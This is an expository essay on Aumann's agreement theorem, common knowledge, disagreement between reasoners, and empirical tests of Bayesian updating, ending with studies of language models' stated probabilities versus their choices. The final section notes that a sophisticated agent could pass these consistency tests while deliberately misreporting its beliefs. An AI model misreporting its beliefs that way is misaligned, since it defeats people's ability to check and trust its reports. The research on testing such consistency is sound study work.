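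A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. To find what is common knowledge, we start with the true state and add every state that Ann can't distinguish from it. We then add every state that Bob can't distinguish from any of those, and keep alternating between Ann and Bob until neither adds a new state. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state in this final set, $P$. Before Ann and Bob speak, $P$ contains all four states, so nothing about how the coins landed is common knowledge.

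Aumann's theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. The proof is short. The set $P$ consists of whole groups from Ann's partition, $P_1$, $P_2$ and so on. If it is common knowledge that her probability for event $A$ is $q$, then it is $q$ in each of these groups, so $p(A\cap P_j)=q\,p(P_j)$. Adding up the groups gives

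$$p(A\cap P)=q\,p(P)$$

so $q$ is the prior probability of $A$ given $P$. But $P$ also consists of whole groups from Bob's partition, so his probability must equal the same number.

Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Aumann gives an abstract example with four states, which can be retold as a police inquiry. One of four employees is a thief, and each is equally likely to be the one. Adams and Brown work upstairs, Clark and Davis work downstairs, and Adams and Davis are women. An inspector has found out which floor the thief works on, and it is upstairs. A sergeant has found out only whether the thief is Davis, and she is not. The inspector therefore thinks the chance that the thief is a woman is one half, and the sergeant thinks it is one third.

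The inspector and the sergeant can each work out the other's opinion. The inspector knows that Davis is innocent, so the sergeant must put the probability at one third. The sergeant knows that the inspector would put it at one half whichever floor it was. They still disagree because their opinions are not common knowledge. As far as the sergeant knows, the thief could be Clark, in which case the inspector would be unsure whether the sergeant had identified Davis.

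When the sergeant announces "one third", the inspector learns nothing new about the thief. But his announcement makes it common knowledge that Davis is innocent. If the thief worked downstairs, the inspector would now conclude that it was Clark and say "zero". She says "one half" again, so the sergeant rules out Clark and agrees with her.

### What fails with a non-Bayesian partner

The proof requires each person's number to be the correct conditional probability, given her information, in every state in $P$, and a non-Bayesian's number may not be. The doctor who ignores base rates says "90%", while an observer who knows her method says "8.3%". They could announce these figures to each other until both were common knowledge and still disagree. Yet the observer has learned everything she knows about the test, so he can extract someone's information without ever reaching agreement with her.

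Aumann thought his result might count as evidence against the assumption of a common prior, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. But he added that they may also disagree because they suspect each other of systematic biases, like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described two years earlier.

If Ann thinks Bob may be careless, that is enough to keep Aumann's theorem from applying, even if Bob is a perfect Bayesian, because $P$ can then include states in which his number isn't a conditional probability. Aaronson's talk *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015) accordingly describes two agents who have common knowledge of each other's honesty and rationality.

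Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that a little suspicion can justify only a little disagreement. Ann's estimate has to be an average of what she would believe if Bob were careful and what she would believe if he weren't, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. In the coin example, this gives 2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 50%, which is 83% again. If she thinks the chance of carelessness is small, her estimate must be close to the one she would reach if she were sure Bob was careful.

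This is right only if the chance is still small after Bob has spoken, and a surprising statement can make a small chance large. Suppose he looks at ten coins and reports that all of them landed heads. A careful speaker would have reason to report this about once in a thousand games. If Ann initially thought there was a 1% chance that Bob would say this whatever he saw, that chance is now 91%.

### How much evidence lies behind an opinion

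Even a perfect Bayesian's number may leave the observer unsure what the speaker saw. In another of Aumann's examples, two people know nothing about a coin's bias and consider every value equally likely. Ann tosses it four times and gets three heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. Bob, who has tossed it separately, says "one third". Ann doesn't know how many tosses he had, and her best estimate depends on it:

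| Tosses behind Bob's "one third" | Heads he saw | Ann's estimate if she knew this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 57% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 2 | 46% |
| 10 | 3 | 44% |

Ann therefore needs a prior over how much evidence Bob had. Suppose both know that each tossed the coin either once or four times, with equal probability. After hearing each other's first figures, Ann moves to 55% and Bob to 45%. Ann would have moved to 48% if she had tossed the coin only once, so Bob can now tell that she tossed it four times. Ann can likewise tell that Bob had four tosses, and they both settle on 50%.

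All of this depends on Ann knowing how Bob turns tosses into a probability. If he reported the share of heads he had seen, "one third" would mean one head in three tosses or two in six. He could not have reported it after one toss or four.

Aumann acknowledges that his theorem assumes each person knows the other's partition, meaning what the other would have learned in each state. He considers this harmless, because a full description of a state of the world includes how each person gets information. That is enough for the proof, but an observer then has the difficulty of forming a prior over states that describe in detail how other people learn things.

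In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson also points out that if two people's brains can each store a certain number of bits, they might need bigger brains to reason about all the states those brains could be in. He leaves this problem unresolved, but notes that only a small part of anyone's brain is likely to bear on the topic of conversation. That is a fair reply if the topic is a coin, but it is less convincing for politics, where almost anything in a person's history could affect what she says.

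### How conversations reach agreement

Ann and Bob agreed after three rounds of announcements. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people with a common prior and finitely many groups in their partitions will always eventually agree if they keep announcing their current probabilities and revising them. Agreement can come suddenly, after both have repeated the same conflicting probabilities for an arbitrarily large number of rounds.

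People can also agree without learning what they jointly know. Suppose Ann sees one of two tossed fair coins, Bob sees the other, and each estimates the chance that the coins match. Both say "50%" whatever they see, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other's estimates, although either could find out the answer by asking what the other saw.

According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, such cases are rare. With probability 1, one step of their process brings people to the conclusion they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. In the coin example, if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, Ann says "51%" after seeing heads and "49%" after seeing tails, so Bob can tell what she saw and whether the coins match. But if Ann rounds to the nearest 10%, she says "50%" either way and Bob learns nothing. The result is therefore least helpful with people who calculate roughly,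 as most people do.

Aaronson asked how long agreement takes, expecting that honest people might disagree simply because they don't have time to share everything they know. He found instead that the number of messages doesn't depend on how much they know. To have a probability of at least $1-\delta$, by their common prior, of agreeing to within $\varepsilon$, they need on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

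messages. For a 90% chance of agreeing to within ten percentage points, this is about a thousand, and each message can be as short as two bits. While two people are likely to disagree by a wide margin, each announcement is likely to move the listener's estimate substantially. A Bayesian's estimate does not drift in a predictable direction, and it has to stay between 0 and 1, so it can make only a limited number of such moves.

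Aaronson also showed that people with limited computing power could imitate this conversation, but the time they would need grows exponentially with $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. That expression is a billion for the figures above, and he says the procedure isn't practical.

Suppose Alice and Bob are Bayesians with a common prior. Bob says there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice, having heard him, says 90%. Aaronson points out that she should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. If she expected it to be lower, she would be expecting him to have good reasons for that, and she should already have lowered her own estimate. In ordinary arguments, however, Alice can safely predict that Bob will barely change his estimate.

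Alice's success in predicting this shows that some premise has failed, but she can't tell which one. Bob may not take her opinion as seriously as he should, they may have started with different priors, or she may be overconfident. She can't settle it by rereading what they said. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, can be rational in some context. To judge whether this one was rational, Alice would need to know what Bob might have seen.

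### Beliefs about beliefs

In the second round with the two coins, Bob's answer depended on what he thought of Ann. It might also depend on what he thinks she thinks of him, and so on. The economist John Harsanyi introduced a way to handle these beliefs about beliefs in papers of 1967 and 1968. He described each agent by a type, which consists of the agent's private information and a probability distribution over the facts and the other agents' types. These types are narrower than the ones in earlier sections because they are all Bayesian.

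Suppose Bob is either trusting, meaning he is sure that Ann is careful, or wary, meaning he thinks there is a 20% chance that she says "50%" whatever she sees. After seeing heads and hearing her say "50%", he says "100%" if he is trusting and "83%" if he is wary. Ann can infer from either answer both what he saw and what he thinks of her. She doesn't have to write down an endless list of beliefs about beliefs, because each of Bob's types has beliefs about her types, which have their own beliefs about his.

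A short list like this may leave out the real Bob. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that a single set of types can cover every possibility of this kind. They begin with an agent's probabilities for the facts. They then add her probabilities for the facts and the other agent's first-level probabilities together, and continue upward, requiring each level to be consistent with the ones below it. If $S$ is the set of facts and $T$ the set of all such hierarchies, then, under mild technical conditions,

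$$T \cong \Delta(S\times T)$$

where $\Delta$ means the set of all probability distributions. In other words, each hierarchy corresponds to exactly one distribution over the facts and the other agent's hierarchies, so there is nothing left to add on top.

$T$ contains a type for every hierarchy, but, as with strategies, there are too many for a prior to give each one positive weight. It also contains no type for someone who lacks coherent probabilities, such as the football fan whose credences sum to 1.05 or the woman who prefers a bet on the coin to a bet either on or against the wrestler. The doctor who ignores base rates does have a type, because her 90% and 10% sum to 1. But her type describes only what she believes, so the observer has to supply the connection between her beliefs and the test result.

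In 1996 Larry Epstein and Tan Wang extended the construction to include people who avoid unknown odds, by describing agents through their preferences between acts instead of their probabilities. In 2016 Jayant Ganguli, Aviad Heifetz and Byung Soo Lee proved that a set of this kind exists under weaker conditions. Epstein and Wang require, for example, that an agent never prefers an act that pays less in every state. The football fan, who will pay $105 for a certain $100, doesn't meet that condition.

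Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a different limit in 2006. They call Bob's strongest belief about Ann, the one that implies all his other beliefs about her, his "assumption". In their example, Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes Bob's assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, Bob has described her correctly in her view, so she should believe his assumption is right. If she doesn't, he has described her incorrectly in her view, so she should believe it is wrong. Ann therefore cannot have the beliefs described, although each part of the description makes sense.

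Brandenburger and Keisler prove that any model of beliefs rich enough to express such statements must leave out some belief that an agent could describe. This doesn't contradict Mertens and Zamir, who set out to cover every hierarchy of probabilities, not every statement about those hierarchies. The result resembles the diagonal argument about prediction, but it concerns what agents can believe about each other before either acts.

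An observer rarely needs to know another agent's whole hierarchy of beliefs. For example, if Bob reports on a coin he saw before he hears from Ann, his beliefs about her don't affect his report. Ann only needs to know how he gets from what he saw to the number he reports.

### The dispute over modesty

Aumann's theorem inspired the rule that Yudkowsky called the Modesty Argument, which Finney's coins were meant to refute. Yudkowsky opposed the rule, while the economist Robin Hanson, who co-wrote *Are Disagreements Honest?*, defended something close to it.

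Cowen and Hanson imagine that John and Mary hear a noise and see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevrolet. Both know that first impressions can be wrong. If Mary wants the truth, she has no reason to give her own impression more weight just because it is hers. If she has better eyesight, both of them should give her impression more weight. If they disagree about who has better eyesight, that is another question of fact, and they should combine their information about that too.

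Cowen and Hanson extend the argument to people who reason imperfectly. They compare a person to a company with many irrational employees and a rational chief executive, who treats their reports as data and corrects for their biases. Two such companies should not knowingly disagree in their official statements, even if the executives' corrections are often mistaken.

Hanson's *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) considers people who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't do all the calculations. If they agree that their estimates pass certain easy consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about something only if they also disagree about an average error. An average over all possible states is the same number in every state, so nothing Mary saw out of the window could be evidence about it. In this model, a lasting disagreement about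 the car amounts to a disagreement about who makes larger mistakes.

Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They suggest that people start out believing, without evidence, that they reason better than others, yet criticise everyone else for the same habit. They therefore conclude that most disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people break rules of reasoning that they expect others to follow.

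Yudkowsky replied that moving toward the middle may help the group without helping the person who was right. Suppose he is 99% sure that natural selection is true, a creationist gives it a 1% chance, and it is true. Their log losses are 0.01 and 4.61. If both moved to 50%, each would have a loss of 0.69. The total would fall from 4.6 to 1.4, but Yudkowsky's own loss would rise. The compromise would make sense for someone who didn't know which of the two he was, but Yudkowsky denied being in that position. He argued by analogy that a dreamer's conviction that he is awake gives a person who is awake no reason to doubt that he is.

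Yudkowsky also described a dispute between the telephone company Verizon and a customer called George. Verizon quoted 0.002 cents per kilobyte but charged 0.002 dollars. Five levels of staff told George that the two prices were the same. Yudkowsky thought it would be absurd to say that George should have begun to doubt his arithmetic.

Whether George should have doubted it depends on how the staff reached their opinion. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that he has made a mistake after checking his work. If each of the five had done the calculation independently, and each was nine times as likely to contradict him if he was wrong as if he was right, their combined likelihood ratio would be 59,049 to 1. The odds would then be about six to one against him. But if all five were repeating the same figure from the same screen, the ratio would be only 9 to 1, and George could still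 be over 99.9% sure. He doesn't need to think himself cleverer than they are. (The probabilities are illustrations.)

Hanson answered in the same discussion that the impression of being in such a situation is a very unreliable sign that one is. He guessed that the company is right in most disputes with its customers, and that people hear about George because his case is unusual. This is a good reason to doubt oneself at first, but it doesn't settle what George should believe after he has checked the sum and found out where the staff got their number.

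### Where a prior came from

John and Mary might say that they simply have different priors, and Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to people who do. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that this excuse is harder to use than it looks, because a person's prior must have come from somewhere. He asks what she would have believed before she knew which prior nature would give her, and calls this her pre-prior. He then requires her prior to be what she would get by updating the pre-prior on the fact that nature gave her and everyone else the priors they have. If $q_i$ is her pre-prior and $p_i$ her prior, this condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is

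$$q_i(E\mid p_1,p_2,\ldots,p_N)=p_i(E)$$

for every event $E$.

In Hanson's example, two astronomers have seen the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose the first has a prior of 80% that it is, and the second 30%. The first astronomer must believe that, if nature had swapped their priors, the chance of an infinite universe would have been 30%. If she thinks the swap was just as likely as what happened, she must also believe that she had a 73% chance of getting the higher prior if the universe is infinite and a 22% chance if it is finite. The second astronomer must believe the same about himself. Each must think that the size of the universe directly influenced their own prior but not the other's.

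Nothing in biology suggests that a girl would be more likely to inherit a gene for optimism in a world where optimism was justified, or that her chance of inheriting it would differ from her brother's. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes pre-rationality as treating the details of one's own creation like an update, and judges that Hanson's case for it is not clearly right. One difficulty is that pre-rationality rules out some beliefs that seem sensible. For example, Mary may believe that if a cult had raised her, she would have been 99% sure that the world would end in 2030, and that she would have been wrong. This violates pre-rationality because her pre-prior, given that she has the cult member's prior, must also put the chance at 99%.

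An observer of a non-Bayesian agent thinks that something went wrong in the process that produced the agent's opinions, and he can hardly deny that it might have gone wrong for him too. Hanson's argument applies best to people who agree that the same fair process produced them both, but it still gives the observer some reason to explain what made his own starting point better.

### Evidence that could settle a particular case

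Hanson is right that feeling certain proves little, since both sides usually feel it. Yudkowsky also has a point that two people can make the same claim about each other without having equally good evidence for it. Whether an observer should follow Hanson or Yudkowsky depends on what he can find out about the other person.

The most direct test of Bob's opinion is whether it would have been different if the facts were different. Ann can show Bob a coin that she knows is tails and ask him for the probability that it is heads. If he says "0%", he doesn't always say "50%". If he is careless only sometimes, she will need several trials to find out how often. Outside the laboratory, she can look for times when new evidence appeared and see whether he changed his mind. If he would say the same thing whatever the facts were, she should ignore his opinion, however intelligent he is.

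A record of past disagreements also helps if someone else has settled who was right. Suppose Ann and Bob have had 20 such disagreements, and Ann was right in 15. She starts with three equally likely hypotheses: she is right in 70% of their disagreements, Bob is right in 70%, or each is right in half. The record is about 12 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the third, and nearly 5,000 times as likely as under the second. Yet she should be only 68% confident that she is right in their next disagreement, because even under the first hypothesis she is wrong 30% of the time.

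How a person argues can also be evidence. Econlib (2015) discusses Winston Smith, the hero of George Orwell's novel *1984*, who decides that he must be mad because his interrogator O'Brien has already considered and rejected every idea Smith has ever had. Smith reasons as if O'Brien were honestly seeking the truth, but O'Brien tortures him while they argue, which is a good reason to think otherwise.

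Cowen and Hanson list less dramatic signs that someone may be deceiving himself, including self-interest, strong emotion and an unwillingness to consider opposing arguments. They warn that people can choose whichever signs count against their opponents. Ann could guard against this by deciding which signs matter before she knows who shows them, and by removing the names from her answers and Bob's before giving them to a third person.

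None of these tests would help the two astronomers if they had the same data, equally good records and no visible reason for bias. To keep different priors, each would have to claim some advantage in how they formed their own, and neither would have any evidence of one.

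## Whether behaviour can show that an agent is not Bayesian

If Ann tells Bob that he reasons badly, he can reply that he reasons well from assumptions she doesn't share. Economists have shown that this reply can account for almost any belief Bob might come to hold, as long as nobody knows what evidence he expected to see. The reply is much harder to defend once somebody has asked him what he expected.

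### Biases that fit Bayes' rule

In the earlier example, one person in five is sick, and the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A patient who ignores the base rate raises her probability of being sick from 20% to 75% after a positive result and lowers it to 12.5% after a negative one. The correct figures are 43% and 3%. Yet a Bayesian would give the same wrong answers if she believed that the test was positive for 45% of the sick and 3.75% of the healthy. Her likelihood ratio for a positive result would be 12, which turns odds of 1:4 into 3:1. An observer who hears only the patient's probabilities before and after the test can't tell whether the patient ignored the base rate or misjudged the test.

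Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, prove that a biased rule for revising beliefs is equivalent to Bayes' rule with a possibly misspecified model of the signals if and only if the prior lies in the relative interior of the convex hull of the posteriors that the rule produces. With finitely many posteriors, this means that the prior is a weighted average of them with all weights positive, which is how *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) states the condition.

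The weights are the frequencies with which the agent must expect to reach each posterior. For the patient they are 12% and 88%, because 0.12 × 75% + 0.88 × 12.5% = 20%. Write $\lambda_s$ for the weight on signal $s$, $h_i(s)$ for her posterior probability of state $i$ after that signal, and $p_i$ for her prior. Her model must then give the signal, in state $i$, a probability of

$$\hat P(s\mid i)=\frac{\lambda_s\,h_i(s)}{p_i}$$

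For a positive result in a sick patient, this is 0.12 × 0.75 / 0.2 = 45%.

According to Bohren and Hauser, many of the biases that economists study meet the condition, including overreaction and confirmation bias. The condition fails when every possible signal moves the agent's belief in the same direction. The doctor who ignores base rates says either "90%" or "10%" after a test for a disease that 1% of patients have. If she also says "1%" before the test, either result raises her estimate, and no weighted average of 90% and 10% equals 1%. But her answers after the test could also come from a Bayesian with a prior of 50%, so the observer has to ask for her prior before he can use the condition to show that she is not Bayesian.

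### How much an observer can reject

The condition extends a result in Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*. They argue that laboratory data test a theory of updating jointly with the subjects' ideas about the experiment. Without limits on those ideas, "anything goes", and even apparent overconfidence or stubbornness is consistent with standard updating. For example, someone who sees a red ball and becomes less confident that it came from the mostly red urn may suspect the experimenter of picking balls to mislead her, though that suspicion is harder to hold if he draws the ball in front of her. Shmaya and Yariv find that standard updating has testable implications when the procedure restricts what subjects can suppose.

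Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, gives the observer excellent data and still finds that he can reject very little. The observer sees the exact beliefs of a large group of identical people before and after each receives a signal, but not what they expected the signals to be. Molavi proves that their beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule if and only if the mean of the posteriors is uniformly absolutely continuous with respect to the prior. In other words, there must be some constant $c$ such that, for every event $E$,

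$$\text{mean posterior of }E\;\le\; c\times\text{prior of }E$$

When there are finitely many possibilities, this excludes only giving positive probability to something previously ruled out. If a man is certain on Monday that his brother is innocent, and on Tuesday thinks there is a 30% chance that his brother is guilty, no Bayesian model can explain the change. If he had allowed even a one-in-a-billion chance of guilt on Monday, a Bayesian model could explain it.

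The doctor can meet this weaker condition. Suppose she believes that 98% of tests come back blank, that a blank result proves the patient is healthy, and that the other 2% are split equally between positive and negative. Her expected posterior is then 0.98 × 0 + 0.01 × 90% + 0.01 × 10% = 1%, as Bayes' rule requires. No test ever comes back blank, but she could have expected most of them to. Molavi uses the same method in an example where everybody's belief starts at 50% and ends at 80% or 100%.

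The literature contains stricter conditions because other economists assume more about the agent's model of the signals. For finitely many possibilities and signals, the conditions are as follows:

| What the observer assumes about the agent's model | Her beliefs fit Bayes' rule if and only if |
|---|---|
| She thought every signal that occurs was possible | She never gives positive probability to something she had ruled out |
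| She also expected no signals that cannot occur | Her prior is a weighted average of her posteriors, with every weight positive |
| She is right about how often each signal occurs | Her prior equals the actual average of her posteriors |

According to Molavi, observing the agent for longer doesn't help if the observer still knows nothing about her model. Seeing some of her signals doesn't help either if she might have others that he can't see. The hypothesis that the doctor expects blank tests is still implausible, because any Bayesian who began with a little doubt about that model would have abandoned it after a thousand patients without a blank. An observer can therefore give the hypothesis a very low prior, although her diagnoses alone don't refute it.

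### Beliefs that should not drift

The condition in the table's last row comes from a basic property of Bayesian beliefs. They form a martingale, which means that the agent's expected next belief is always her present one. If $Q$ is her own prior over states and signals, then

$$\sum_s Q(s)\,Q(i\mid s)=\sum_s Q(i,s)=Q(i)$$

A person who expects to be more worried after tomorrow's test has a reason to be more worried today.

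The average in the equation uses her own probabilities for the signals, while an observer's records reflect the true ones. In the population above, 42% of tests are positive, so the beliefs of patients who ignore the base rate will average 39% after the test, although they all started at 20%. This change shows that the patients either revised their beliefs incorrectly or had wrong expectations about the test. The observer has to rule out wrong expectations before concluding that they are not Bayesian.

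In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turn the martingale property into a test that needs only a record of changing beliefs. Let $p_t$ be the agent's probability for some event at time $t$. They measure movement by the squared change in her belief, and uncertainty by $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.25 when she is at 50% and zero when she is certain. Since her expected next belief is $p_t$,

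$$E\big[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\big]=E\big[p_{t+1}^2\big]-p_t^2=p_t(1-p_t)-E\big[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\big]$$

So on average, movement must equal the fall in uncertainty, both in each step and over a whole series of steps.

Suppose a woman is following a trial, and her probability of a conviction goes from 50% to 90%, back to 50% and up to 90% again. Each step is a change of 0.4, so her total movement is 3 × 0.4² = 0.48. Her uncertainty falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a reduction of 0.16. Her total movement is therefore three times the reduction in her uncertainty.

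This one path does not show that the woman is not Bayesian, because the equality holds only on average. Suppose that the first day's news moves a Bayesian's probability of a conviction from 50% to 90% or 10%, with equal chance. From 90%, the second day's news has an 80% chance of making a conviction certain and a 20% chance of returning her to 50%. From 10%, the chances are the same, but with acquittal in place of conviction. If she returns to 50%, the third day is like the first. This happens in one case in five, and gives a movement of 0.48 and a reduction of 0.16, like the woman's. The other four cases have a movement of 0.17 and a reduction of 0.25. Both quantities average 0.232.

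With 100 separate trials of this kind, an average excess movement of 0.05 would be about three standard errors from zero, which is hard to explain by chance. The same average from 100 people watching a single trial would be much weaker evidence, because they would all be reacting to the same news.

The patients show what the test can detect. Suppose that each patient eventually learns whether he is sick, so that uncertainty falls from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to zero. One patient follows Bayes' rule, another under-reacts by taking the square root of the likelihood ratio, and a third ignores the base rate:

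| Patient | After a positive test | After a negative test | Average after the test | Average total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 43% | 3% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Under-reacts | 30% | 9% | 18% | 0.14 |
| Ignores the base rate | 75% | 12.5% | 39% | 0.30 |

The observer can calculate movement without seeing the test results or knowing how reliable the test is. At each step, movement is expected to exceed uncertainty reduction by $(1-2p_t)$ times the expected change in her belief. Movement is too large if her belief tends to fall from above 50% or rise from below it, and too small if it tends to move the other way. When her belief is exactly 50%, the expected excess is zero however she revises it, so comparing movement with uncertainty reduction can't reveal a bias in that step.

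A Bayesian with a wrong model can fail the movement test, just as it can fail the drift test, because the test compares the agent's beliefs with what really happens. In most uses the observer has to assume that people know roughly how often each kind of news arrives.

### Choosing the evidence

An observer who controls the evidence can look for signals that would expose a particular bias. Yiling Chen and colleagues study this in *Bias Detection via Signaling* (2024). In their model, a biased agent's new belief is a weighted average of her prior and the correct posterior. The observer can't see her beliefs, but he sees her actions and knows which action would be best for her at each belief.

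Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of being ill and treats anyone above 50%. An observer who wants to know whether she moves at least half as far as she should can show her evidence that would take a Bayesian to 80%. Moving exactly halfway would bring her to 50%, so she will treat the patient if she moves further than that and won't if she moves less. Evidence that should take her to 95% is too strong, because moving halfway would bring her to 57.5% and she would treat the patient anyway. Evidence that should take her to 40% is too weak, because even a Bayesian wouldn't treat. Chen and colleagues characterise the cases in which a single signal is enough, and give an efficient algorithm for finding the best signals. The method requires knowing the doctor's prior and threshold, and it tests for one kind of bias.

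Changing the base rate distinguishes a patient who ignores it from a Bayesian who gave the same answers because she misjudged the test. If half the population is sick, the patient who ignores the base rate will still say "75%" after a positive result, while the Bayesian will say "92%". Bohren and Hauser find that no single model of the signals can reproduce base-rate neglect at every prior.

But a patient who under-reacts in the square-root way behaves at every base rate like a Bayesian who thinks the test is positive for 80% of the sick and 46% of the healthy. He may not be making a mistake. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) points out that some statisticians recommend giving the evidence less than full weight to guard against having the wrong model. An economist might call the same practice a bias.

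Distrust of a source can also look like under-reaction, but it produces a distinctive pattern. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) compare two text messages asking for money. One is from a family member, who would send it with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 otherwise. The other is from an acquaintance, who would send it with probability 0.0002 if in need and 0.0001 otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, so someone who trusts these figures completely and starts out 50% confident that the sender is in need should end up 67% confident for either sender.

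Now suppose she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the sender is a scammer, who always asks for money. She still reaches 67% for the family member but only 52% for the acquaintance, because a scam is a much better explanation for a message that is otherwise so unlikely. In Noor and Yang's model, the agent applies Bayes' rule to the likelihoods

$$\tau\,\sigma(s\mid\omega)+(1-\tau)\,\rho(s\mid\omega)$$

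where $\sigma$ gives the stated probability of signal $s$ in state $\omega$, $\tau$ is her trust in it, and $\rho$ describes what she suspects instead.

Under the prominent non-Bayesian rules that Noor and Yang review, including those that raise the prior or the likelihood to a power, making a signal rarer by the same factor in every state leaves the posterior unchanged. So an observer can make the signal rarer while keeping the likelihood ratio fixed. If the agent then reacts less, distrust of the signal explains her behaviour better than these rules do. Noor and Yang report an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they weren't completely confident in the information they had received. Some of what psychologists have recorded as conservatism may therefore come from Bayesian subjects who doubt the experimenter.

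Information can make a non-Bayesian agent's decisions worse. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) proves, for certain classes of updating rule, that strictly better information is always strictly more valuable only under Bayes' rule. The doctor who ignores base rates is an example of information doing harm. Out of 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease. Without a test, she treats nobody and makes 10 mistakes. With the test, she treats everyone who tests positive, including 99 healthy people, and misses one who is ill, so she makes 100 mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a Bayesian who knew how the test worked would have ignored it.

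### People and ChatGPT with bingo cages

The economists Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether designed experiments that leave subjects little room for unusual priors. They put two kinds of balls into two bingo cages, A and B, in different proportions, and told the subjects the proportions. A random device, such as a die, selected a cage with known odds. The experimenters drew balls from that cage, replacing each one, and showed them to the subjects, who had to say which cage the balls had more likely come from. The subjects did not find out during the experiment whether they were right, which limited how much they could learn from one trial to the next.

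*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the choices of 257 students in California and 79 in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin students received $20 for each correct answer in three randomly selected trials. The paper also used data from Charles Holt and Angela Smith, whose 46 subjects reported a probability for cage A under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. Mu and colleagues scored performance by dividing a subject's chance of picking the right cage by a perfect Bayesian's chance.

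People scored above 96% in both kinds of experiment, and Bayes' rule was the best single model of their choices overall. The best group was nearly Bayesian, but a significant share overweighted either the sample or the prior.

A score of 96% is weaker evidence of Bayesian reasoning than it sounds. Suppose two thirds of the balls in cage A are red, half of those in cage B are red, and the die has a one-in-three chance of selecting A. After six draws, a Bayesian picks A only if at least five balls are red. Someone who ignores the die picks A if at least four are red. They disagree only when exactly four balls are red, which happens in about 27% of trials, so the person who ignores the die still scores 93%. Someone who always picks B, whatever the draws, scores 94%. A choice between two cages shows only which cage someone thinks is more likely, so each person's pattern of errors and the probabilities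 that Holt and Smith collected are better evidence than the average score.

Mu and colleagues gave the same problems to several now-old versions of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 scored 12.1% below the human subjects on the Wisconsin design and 21.9% below them on Holt and Smith's. GPT-4 did about as well as the human subjects, and GPT-4o scored 1% and 3.5% above them, respectively. In a limited test, o1 scored close to 100%.

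The models also wrote out their reasoning. GPT-3.5 often left out the prior, while GPT-4 generally recognised that the problem called for Bayes' rule but then made mistakes in the algebra. Written reasoning is more informative than a list of choices if it actually produced the answer.

### Whether stated beliefs are the ones behind choices

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test part of that assumption. They ask a language model for the probability that a patient has some condition. In a fresh conversation, they ask whether it would diagnose the same patient with the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They then check whether an agent that held the stated belief could have made those choices.

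They assume that the agent's utilities, which may be unknown, depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the condition. They also let the agent choose with some randomness, as in softmax choice. Such an agent must pass two tests. First, among patients with the same stated probability, its choices must carry no further information about who is ill. Second, as the stated probability rises, its choices must shift towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill.

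To see why the first requirement matters, suppose a model outputs a 30% probability of a condition for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the condition in 40 patients, of whom 20 have it, while only 10 of the other 60 do. Its diagnoses then reflect something about the patients that the 30% probability leaves out.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first requirement, but the size of the failures varied greatly. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama, about 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and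 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek. In some combinations the estimated improvement was zero or slightly negative.

The models did better on the second requirement. In nine combinations, choices moved clearly in the right direction as stated probabilities rose. In six, the results were consistent with weak movement in that direction. In one, Llama on fever, choices violated the requirement.

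These failures are evidence against the stated numbers, but they don't show that the models lack coherent beliefs, because a model might have consistent beliefs and report them badly. Rounding could also cause a failure, if a model said "30%" both for patients it considered slightly more likely than that to be ill and for patients it considered slightly less likely. Yamin and colleagues say that passing would be closer to failing to falsify the report than to proving it, and that a sophisticated agent could pass while misreporting on purpose.

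They also tested coherence directly, using the same equation as the martingale property. They asked each model for the probability of the condition, its probability given each possible value of some further fact about the patient, and the probability of each value. The average of the conditional answers, weighted by the probabilities of the values, should equal the first answer. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well on the tests of their choices did not necessarily do well on this one.

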